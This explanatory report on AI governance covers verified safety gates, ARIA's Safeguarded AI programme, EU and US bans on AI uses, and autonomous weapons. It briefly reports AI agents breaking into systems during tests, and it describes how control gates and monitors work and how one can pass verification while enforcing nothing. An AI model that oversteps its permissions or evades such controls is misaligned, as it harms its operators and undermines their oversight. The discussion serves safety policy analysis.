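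- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen, or how improbable it must be;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. The world model describes how fast rivers can fill it and how fast each gate can empty it. The specification requires that the chance that water flows over the dam stay below one in a million a year. The verifier has to show that the AI's decisions meet this limit for every inflow the world model allows.

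The world model can be inexact, but Dalrymple and colleagues want it to err on the side of caution where possible, by including everything that could happen even if it also includes things that could not. If the greatest inflow on record is 300 cubic metres a second, the designers might allow for anything up to 500. But if they allow for 5,000, perhaps no set of decisions would keep the dam safe at every inflow in the model, so they could not prove it safe. The range of −1 to 2 in the ReLU example was also too wide to allow a proof.

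If the world model leaves something out, the guarantee may fail. Suppose the proof gives a risk of one in a million, but the engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a flood will exceed the model's limit this year. They can then guarantee only that the total risk is below about 1.0001 per cent. A better proof would barely change that figure, so they should work on the hydrology instead.

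An AI could learn a world model from data instead of having engineers write it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model's simplified picture departs from its environment. However, a learned model can be accurate on average and still fail when it matters. For example, a reservoir model that is right on 999 days out of 1,000 may be wrong on the day of a flood. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to rely on, because an error at any stage from observation to action can lead to an unsafe decision.

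Another approach is to extract what the AI has learned and verify that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates this with a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how she recognises her mother. Engineers could verify the steering program like any other software. This would work well where people can write what the AI has learned as ordinary code, but much of what makes language models useful probably can't be written that way.

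### Proving the gate instead of the model

In one variant, engineers put a small, ordinary program between the agent and the world, and prove that the program blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent tries to do. They don't need to prove anything about the model itself.

Suppose the client wants the twelve-person firm's invoice agent to pay only suppliers on a list and never more than $10,000 a day. The gate keeps a running total, s, of the day's payments, starting at zero. When the agent asks to pay an amount m, the gate allows it only if the supplier is on the list, m is positive, and s + m is no more than 10,000. If the gate allows the payment, it adds m to s. The total starts within the limit, an approved payment keeps it within the limit, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. So the agent can never spend more than $10,000 a day, even if a criminal has taken control of the model.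 The client can therefore limit the harm the model can do with the money without predicting what the model will do.

The proof holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. *Containment Verification* (2026), which develops this approach, therefore recommends also isolating the agent from other systems. Its proof covers a mathematical description of the gate, not the running Python program, and leaves out timing, hardware faults and simultaneous events. If two payments of $6,000 arrived together, a badly written gate might check each against a total of zero and approve both.

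The researchers also found that a gate could pass verification and monitor nothing. A programmer might write a rule about an action called "transfer" when the action is named "pay" in the agent's tool. The rule would never apply, so the agent would never break it, and the verifier would accept it. The researchers suggest checking that every safety rule covers at least one situation that can arise.

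The larger limitation is that a gate can enforce only rules about things it can observe. It can check a supplier's name and the size of a payment, but it cannot detect that an invoice is forged. If the agent sends email, the gate can restrict the recipients but cannot prove that the text is honest.

Gates can also stop an agent from doing something wrong without getting it to do the job properly. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that checking actions as an agent runs is the most mature approach and the only one in production use, but that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. A gate that has to approve whole programs rather than single actions also runs into the theoretical limits described earlier, as the title of *No finite rulebook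 can certify every safe program* (2026) suggests.

### ARIA's change of plan

The British government has funded a large test of these ideas. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers. By April 2025, nine teams were due to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had suggested applications in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

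In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled a competition shortly before applications closed. It would have given an organisation £18 million to train AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have the skills he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway.

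ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events disproved the original plan's assumption that companies might not make the most dangerous general-purpose models openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, wrote in the revised plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead use AI to write verified software that can withstand attacks.

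By December 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team to build security-critical software for real use. There is good reason to expect results. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

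The rest of the programme has mostly produced foundations so far. ARIA lists 22 theory projects intended to lead to a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA's December description of the programme does not include a frontier AI controlling a physical system under the kind of guarantee first planned. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

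Sceptics could, with some justice, call this a retreat to ordinary software, where verification already worked. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the spread of dangerous models, and has not said that world models are impossible. The theory teams are still working on them, and Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Still, the programme has largely given up on the part of its plan most relevant to whether society can control frontier AI, because a gatekeeper offers no protection against a dangerous model that people can run without one.

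### The case against proofs about the world

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. More recently, firms have spent heavily on self-driving cars and used formal methods for some components, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

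He also thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove a new virus is harmless, someone would have to simulate what it does to a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single simplified cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

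Even a perfect model needs data about starting conditions. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which Dickson says took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. He doubts that advanced AI will help with these problems before it is too late. AI has become much better at writing proofs since he wrote, but proofs don't supply the missing measurements. An AI that could model human biology in such detail might already be one of the systems people needed to control.

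A proof about a machine is also harder to check than a proof about code. If a customer receives a verified drone, the checker can confirm that the proof follows from its assumptions, but somebody has to inspect the drone to find out whether those assumptions are true, and inspect it again after every repair. Ammann treats a version of this as an open problem, since a regulator would need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system it is examining.

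### What the defenders reply

Dickson wrote that advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, pointed out that the 2024 paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm. This correction is important, but the approach still needs a good world model, since an upper limit of one in a million is also worthless if the model leaves out the most likely cause of failure.

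Defenders also say that many useful guarantees are narrower than the ones Dickson attacks. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, for example, does not require simulating a human body. A reader of his essay made this point and quoted other examples from the advocates, such as AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. The same proposals include sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them, so that an altered machine could no longer pass for the verified one. These sensors would reduce the need for inspections, but they are physical devices and might fail.

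Ammann answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the argument continued in the comments. One commenter called it "risible" to claim that anyone could specify and verify important safety properties. The commenter also thought that monitoring a system in use was an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

That last point seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and monitoring can detect when they fail. Under ARIA's plan for physical systems, a main controller would work with a monitor and a simple backup controller, and the proof would cover all three together. At the reservoir, the monitor would compare the measured inflow with the world model's limit of 500 cubic metres a second. If the inflow approached that limit, the backup could open every gate while there was still time.

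### Where each side is right

The defenders are right about software and other closed digital systems. In these systems, the programmer decides what can happen, and a computer can check the proof. Verified firewalls, encryption and gates around agents are realistic goals. Even Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software, though he does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Machines such as aircraft, power grids and insulin pumps are a middle case. Engineers know the relevant physics well and can restrict where the machine operates, so a proof based on a cautious world model is useful evidence. A regulator should ask how the designers chose the model's limits and what the machine does when conditions exceed them. Dickson is right that such a proof is less than a guarantee about the world, but people rely on bridge calculations that have the same limitation.

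Each side is right about a different property of DNA synthesis machines. A manufacturer could plausibly prove that its machine refuses listed sequences, but no one can prove that it will never make anything harmful, because biologists cannot yet tell from a new sequence everything it might do. A machine with the narrower proof would block known pathogens but might still make a new one designed by an AI.

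The sceptics are clearly right about systems that act mainly through people. Defenders have suggested that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems so good at modelling and exploiting human psychology that people can no longer safely deal with them directly. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a cautious world model of human psychology, and nobody appears to have a good answer. If the model allowed for every way people might react to a sentence, the verifier could hardly approve any. The alternative is to limit such systems to tasks whose results a machine can check, such as writing verified code. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would leave. This matters because companies will be tempted to use the same systems without a proof for everything else.

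## Which uses of AI have been outlawed, and do the bans work?

The European Union has outlawed ten uses of AI and several US states have outlawed others, but governments have not agreed on a treaty against autonomous weapons. The newest bans are too recent to judge by results. Large companies will probably obey them, because they have customers and money in the places that passed them. The bans are much harder to enforce against sellers abroad and people who run open-weight models at home.

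### Forbidding an act instead of a technology

A use ban avoids much of the difficulty behind step 2 of the argument. A legislature can forbid employers to use software to read workers' emotions, even if legislators don't know how the software works or what else it might do. They also don't have to define intelligence, which Scherer found awkward, because they can describe the forbidden act instead. This was the appeal of the laws Marcus suggested in 2014 for specific, risky applications.

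In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas argues that all regulation of technology should be "problem-centric". Governments outlaw killing people rather than making knives, so a murderer who uses a rope breaks the same law as one who uses a knife. American regulators already treat ordinary software this way. One agency is responsible for programs in aircraft and another for programs in medical devices, while nobody inspects a student's noughts-and-crosses program. Arkoudas wants governments to decide, before they legislate, which harm they are trying to prevent, what they will give up to prevent it, and what side effects the law might have.

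Arkoudas objects to the EU AI Act because it sorts AI systems from every industry into the same four levels of risk. Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices, is closer to what he wants because each ban addresses a particular problem. But the bans apply only to AI. An employer breaks Article 5 by using software to detect which workers sound unhappy on calls, but not by having a supervisor listen and note the same thing. The knife analogy implies that the law should treat the two alike. The argument for treating them differently is that a supervisor can listen to only one call at a time, while software can score every call and keep the results for years.

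The comparison with knives has another weakness, which is that a law against murder works mostly by punishing people afterwards. For some weapons, governments aren't willing to wait until someone uses them. They forbid making nerve gas as well as releasing it.

### The ten banned practices

Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The last two in the table followed on 2 December 2026. The details come from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and, for the newer bans, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing.

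| Article 5 forbids AI that | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulates or deceives people and so distorts their behaviour | Applies only if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | As above |
| Scores people on their behaviour or personality, so that others treat them badly | Applies only if the data come from an unrelated setting or the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate |
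| Predicts that someone will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Builds face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately | Users may still search for particular people |
| Infers emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Infers race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
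| Identifies people at a distance, in real time, in public places for the police | Searches for certain victims and suspects; specific threats such as terrorism |
| Makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | The person's explicit consent |
| Makes child sexual abuse material | Defences in national law, such as criminal investigation or safety testing |

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is less than half as large. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so the twelve-person firm with $4 million in revenue could be fined at most $280,000. Enforcement started later than the bans. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful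 AI practices to be banned* (2025) noted that member states had until August 2025 to choose a regulator.

The bans differ in how much prediction they require. To act against a toy that encourages children to take risks, a regulator has to show that the toy has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which may mean forecasting how children will respond. The bans on scraping faces and reading workers' emotions should be easier to enforce because they require no such forecast: these acts are illegal whether or not they cause harm.

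The bans still depend partly on the definition of AI. The Commission reads the ban on scraping as applying only if the scraper uses AI. If two companies built the same database of faces, one with AI and one with an ordinary program that copies every picture it finds, only the first would break Article 5. In the Commission's view, data protection law would forbid both.

### Stripping clothes from photographs

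Nudification apps estimate the shape of a person's body from a photograph of them clothed and generate a matching nude image. According to Euronews (2026), by early January 2026 Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of which involved children. The Commission opened an investigation, and X restricted the tool after a public backlash.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not mention such images. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council, which represents member governments, added a ban in March 2026, while the European Parliament proposed its own. The ban took effect eleven months after the Grok scandal. Legislators could move that fast partly because they didn't have to understand how Grok produces an image.

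In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Finland objected that new bans would delay the wider amendments and make the law less predictable for companies, although Ireland supported them. The digital rights network EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the bans through the wrong process, since the Act already provides for regular reviews of the list of banned uses.

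The ban treats sellers and users differently. Nobody may sell a system intended to make these images. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the law if the generator foreseeably and repeatably makes them without significant technical modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. Users break the law only if they set out to make such images, and using a legal system does not excuse them.

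General image generators bring back the problem of prediction, because the company's safeguards have to "reliably prevent" the forbidden images. If people attempted 6,700 an hour, as many as Grok was making, safeguards that stopped 99 per cent would still let through 67 an hour, or about 1,600 a day. The regulation sets no acceptable number. It requires safeguards that match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images, even when people try to get round them. The company has to test its system against attackers to show that it meets this standard. But it must also correct misuse that it notices or that people report, and it can do that without having predicted how people would get round the safeguards.

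The ban is narrower than its publicity suggests. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude images that show neither. It therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini, and may not cover some of the images Grok produced in January. Medical imaging and virtual fitting rooms remain legal, on conditions that usually include the person's consent.

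The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps from spreading. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. The Commission's draft guidelines were open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they knew exactly how the Commission would interpret the ban.

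The app stores are a sensible place to start, though a letter asking for information is not a penalty. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports hundreds of millions of downloads of pornographic deepfake apps, and a few stores supply most phones. *Sexual Deepfakes* also quotes Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, who expects the ban to make this material harder to produce and to force large companies, at least, to think more about safeguards. X restricted Grok months before the ban applied, which suggests that a large company will also respond to an investigation and bad publicity.

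### Stress in a call centre

Suppose a call centre in Lyon buys software that scores the stress in its employees' voices and shows the scores to their managers. Both the vendor, for putting the software on the market, and the call centre, for using it, could be liable under the ban on inferring emotions at work. The same would be true if the people being scored worked from home or were contractors, trainees or applicants, because the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly.

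The first doubt is whether stress counts as an emotion under the Act, whose examples include happiness and contempt but not stress. But the Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, and in its guidelines it rejects both the general monitoring of stress at work and devices that infer anxiety from stress levels. The call centre should therefore assume that the ban applies. It also can't use the way the software works as a defence, because a voice is biometric data.

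The ban would not stop the call centre from having the calls typed up and searching the text for signs of unhappiness, although the employees might mind just as much.

The Commission says the medical exception does not cover software for detecting burnout or depression at work, even if the call centre only wants to spot burnout early. The exception does cover treatment that uses a certified medical device, and emotion recognition that assists an employee with autism. The call centre may also use the software to help an employee practise her telephone manner, provided that the results never reach the personnel department and cannot affect her appraisal or promotion.

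The safety exception covers risks to life and health, not property. A stressed operator in an ordinary call centre rarely endangers anyone, so the exception would not allow monitoring there. The same vendor might lawfully sell its software to a chemical plant, where an operator's lapse of concentration could release something toxic. The plant would need to show that less intrusive methods would not work, limit the monitoring to what was strictly necessary, and keep the scores out of performance reviews.

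Fatigue is different because the Act classes it, like pain, as a physical state. Software that detects that a lorry driver is tired and suggests a break is therefore legal, and the call centre could apparently warn its operators in the same way. But slow, flat speech can mean that someone is tired, bored or sad, and a vendor might rename its stress score a fatigue score. The Commission explicitly rejects a similar trick, in which a vendor calls anger an "attitude". An inspector could test the vendor's claim without access to the model's weights, by running the software on recordings of people who were well rested but upset. If the fatigue score rose, the software would be detecting more than fatigue.

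The call centre may still measure its *customers'* anger, for example to help operators cope with difficult calls, as long as it keeps the operators' side of the conversation out of the analysis. It could then rank operators by how often their callers get angry, and managers would learn a good deal about the operators without inferring any employee's emotions.

The inspector never has to decide whether the software can detect stress. The Act's preamble expresses serious doubts about the science, but the case for the ban doesn't depend on them. Inaccurate scores would misjudge employees, and even accurate ones would intrude on them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the ban was missing from the Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021.

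### Bans in American states

In August 2025, Illinois banned offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can use AI for appointments and notes, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, decide on treatment by itself or detect clients' emotions. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company can therefore avoid the ban by calling its chatbot a companion, and the law does little for people who describe their depression to a general chatbot.

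A Texas law that has applied since January 2026 forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the *intent* to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. This gives honest developers more certainty than the EU's test of what they could reasonably have foreseen. But the law would not cover the imaginary bank described by Etzioni and Etzioni if its loan program had learned from its data to reject Black applicants, because nobody would have intended the discrimination.

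In September 2026 California passed a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The governor had vetoed a bill with a similar aim the previous October. The word "alone" limits such a law, as "solely" limits the EU's ban on crime prediction. If software recommends 200 dismissals and a manager approves them all in an hour, a person has made every decision, but has spent only 18 seconds on each. A ban on decisions by AI alone can protect workers only if the manager has the time, the information and the authority to disagree. Regulators could check how often managers overrule the software, and could ask a manager who had accepted 500 recommendations in a row to explain why.

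### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, so restrictions on weapons have to come from elsewhere. UN talks cover autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes how the December 2021 review conference sent the question back to a group of experts after resistance from Russia, the United States and others.

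The next review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, went a little further but produced no binding agreement. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to procedure, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

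Under the compromise, government experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Countries have now agreed to write something, which they did not do at the 2021 conference. But a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations, so the obstacle is the consensus rule more than a lack of support.

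The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on targeting people is an ordinary use ban, but the ban on unpredictable weapons would require somebody to decide which weapons are predictable, which raises the problem in step 2. An army might cite 1,000 trials without a failure, but an enemy will deliberately change the conditions.

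Supporters of a treaty often cite blinding lasers. In 1995 the parties to the same convention, under the same consensus rule, banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban was narrow enough that armies kept the lasers they use to aim and measure distance, even though these can blind someone by accident. It also came before armies had begun to rely on blinding lasers, so they lost little by giving them up.

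Autonomy is much harder to give up, because it is militarily valuable and weapons with some degree of it are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Compliance would also be hard to check. An inspector can examine a laser and work out what it was built to do, but a drone that needs an operator's approval might not need it after a software update.

Willing countries could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty largely worked, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which suggests that such bans are weakest when countries expect a war. Ukraine is a counterexample. Although it is fighting a war in which drones are central, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під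 час переговорів в ООН* (2026) counts it among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons.

### Nuclear launch

The nuclear powers have come closer to agreement on keeping AI out of the decision to launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

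No inspector checks these political commitments, but they are probably more credible than a promise about drones, because few leaders would want to hand this power to a machine. The more serious gap is that they still allow AI to inform the decision. If an AI system analyses radar data and reports an incoming attack, a president may have only a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. A person would make the decision, but it would depend almost entirely on the program. As with the manager and the 200 dismissals, requiring a person to decide does little good if that person has no independent way to judge.

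### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI.

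A ban on superintelligence would prohibit building it, whatever its owner meant to use it for. The argument for going that far is that a ban on uses assumes somebody chooses the use, and nobody at Anthropic chose the break-ins that its models carried out during tests. If a more capable system could do irreversible damage in the same way, a ban on particular uses would come too late to prevent it. That would be a reason to ban superintelligence outright, as nerve gas is banned, instead of restricting only how it is used, as with knives.

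Arkoudas thinks arguments about runaway machines are badly flawed and that governments should wait for evidence of specific threats. He noted that ordinary software errors had, at the time, done far more damage than AI. That may well still be true, but it compares past harms, and the signatories are worried about an unprecedented one.

Unlike a ban on uses, a ban on development would require officials to predict, before a training run begins, whether it might produce superintelligence. They would probably resort to a limit on computation, which would go out of date like the thresholds in the frontier laws. Such a ban might still be easier to police than the ban on nudification apps, because few organisations can train a frontier model, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can make a fake nude from a photograph. Governments would also have to agree with one another, and the talks in Geneva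 give little reason to expect that soon.

### Vague terms and burdens on victims

Article 5 leaves much open to interpretation, with terms such as "significant harm", "disproportionate" and "identifiable". The German regulator says each case needs its own assessment. A company with a borderline product may not know whether it is breaking the law until a court rules.

Vagueness can also hurt the people the law is meant to protect. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, worries victims will have to prove they are identifiable in an image before they are protected. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher, would rather require whoever creates or shares an image to prove consent.

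The regulation partly matches Semenzin's position. A system intended for making intimate images must come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. That rule doesn't cover a general image generator that somebody misuses. Some of the regulation's terms are vague, but courts already apply standards such as "reasonable care", and a precise list would be easy to evade. If the law named a particular nudification method, sellers would switch to another. The Commission's many worked examples also help clarify the terms, though they don't bind the courts.

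### Police and national security

Critics of use bans point out that governments tend to exempt themselves. These exemptions are largest where a mistake can deprive someone of her freedom. The AI Act does not apply to national security, and its ban on live face recognition has exceptions for police. Police may also use AI to predict where crimes will happen, since the Act's ban on crime prediction covers only predictions about individuals.

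Police can use live face recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They generally need approval from a court or an independent authority before they use it. They also have to assess the effect on people's rights and notify regulators of each use. These controls are stricter than those on most police technology.

But the ban covers only "real-time" identification, which leaves a loophole. In March 2025, a month after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended. If officers film a march and search for the faces a week later, the ban may not apply, though the marchers would probably be just as afraid to attend.

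### Sellers abroad and private users

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that the AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. Fines against those companies can be hard to collect. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American company Clearview AI about €90 million in total for building a database of scraped faces. Clearview denied that they had authority over it. Those cases predate Article 5 or rest on other law, but a regulator enforcing the ban on scraping faces against a similar company would meet the same obstacle.

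Some national authorities may also lack the legal powers they need even in their own countries, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The ban does not protect people outside the EU from European companies, which EDRi complains can still export systems they are barred from selling in the EU.

A larger gap is that the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate. Such cases are left to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize sharing such images when doing so is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

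Open-weight models make the bans harder to enforce. Someone can download an image model, remove its safeguards and pass on the result. If removing them took significant technical modification, the original developer has probably not broken the law. The person who modified the model has broken it if he puts the new version on the market, but he may be anonymous. Under the regulation, developers are expected to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, which reflects the fact that they can't recall copies.

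The ban can still help. Many people who would tap a button in an app will not learn to run an open-weight model, and an app will reach fewer of them if its maker can't advertise it or sell it through the main stores. Sergey Lagodinsky, the member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms, but in practice the ban may have most of its effect through the platforms.

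### What the bans cost

A ban on reading emotions at work rules out good uses along with bad ones. Software that could detect burnout early might spare some employees months of illness, but the Commission's interpretation would forbid it even if most employees wanted it. The Illinois law has a similar drawback. Many patients can't get an appointment with a human therapist, and in a trial published in 2025, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list.

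Arkoudas thinks that legislators habitually underestimate such losses. He cites a German newspaper that blamed street lighting for colds and crime in 1819, and an old fear that trains would tear off passengers' limbs. But he chose both examples from technologies that turned out well. Someone could make an equally persuasive list of technologies that proved harmful, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

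Each ban has to be judged separately. Therabot's staff monitored its messages and could step in, which a company selling a cheap app might not do, so Illinois could reasonably allow supervised chatbots while still banning unsupervised ones. Employees' consent to emotion recognition at work is less meaningful than it looks, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Making fake nudes of people without their consent has no obvious comparable benefit, which is probably why that ban passed so quickly.

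### Harm from legal uses

Article 5 does not ban using AI to pay invoices, write software or test other companies' computer security, and it would be absurd to do so. Yet a forged bill can fool an invoice agent, and Anthropic's models did their damage during security tests. Most uses of AI are legal and useful, so most accidents will probably happen during such uses. Bans therefore need to be combined with rules about how carefully people use AI for permitted purposes. The EU has such rules for uses it classes as high-risk, but they do not yet apply to most systems.

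The Commission can propose additions to Article 5 when it reviews the list, and the nudification ban shows that legislators can sometimes add one within a year. Grok made millions of images in that time. When a harm builds up one victim at a time, a late ban still protects people who have not yet been harmed, but it would not help against an accident that does all its damage at once.

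## Would the three remedies have prevented two real failures?

Transparency, verification and bans on risky uses would probably not have prevented either of two real failures, though some might have exposed the problems earlier. In August 2012, a trading program cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases, automatic limits and a clear rule about when to shut the system down would have helped more. These are judgements about what would have happened, so nobody can check them directly.

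### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It followed rules that people had written by hand and used no trained model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, explained what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

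The router still contained an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The feature sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so the old feature would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest it. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the feature and reused the switch that had turned the old feature on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

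When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. The eighth ran the old feature and kept trading for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted.

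From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old feature. These emails could have warned Knight, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run the old feature too.

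An engineer could have predicted this failure exactly by reading the code and checking what was on each server, but nobody at Knight did. Because the program was predictable, the case supports step 2 of the argument only weakly.

### What each remedy would have changed at Knight

The natural specification for the router is that it never trades more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. A proof of this would have failed in 2005, when Knight moved the counter, and the firm would have had to repair or delete the old feature. But that would have happened only if the proof covered code that Knight no longer used, and a firm that did not retest that code would be unlikely to have kept a proof of it up to date.

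A correct proof about the new code alone would not have prevented the failure, because the eighth server was not running that code. Knight could have caught this without a proof by comparing a fingerprint of the code on each server with the fingerprint of the approved version. Even that may have been more than it needed, since the SEC thought a simple double-check by a second person could have averted the episode.

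Disclosure would probably have done little to prevent Knight's failure. Knight already had to keep a written description of its controls, partly to help the SEC's inspectors, and the description was still incomplete and partly wrong a year after this requirement took effect. Even an accurate description would not have mentioned the missed server, because nobody at Knight knew about it.

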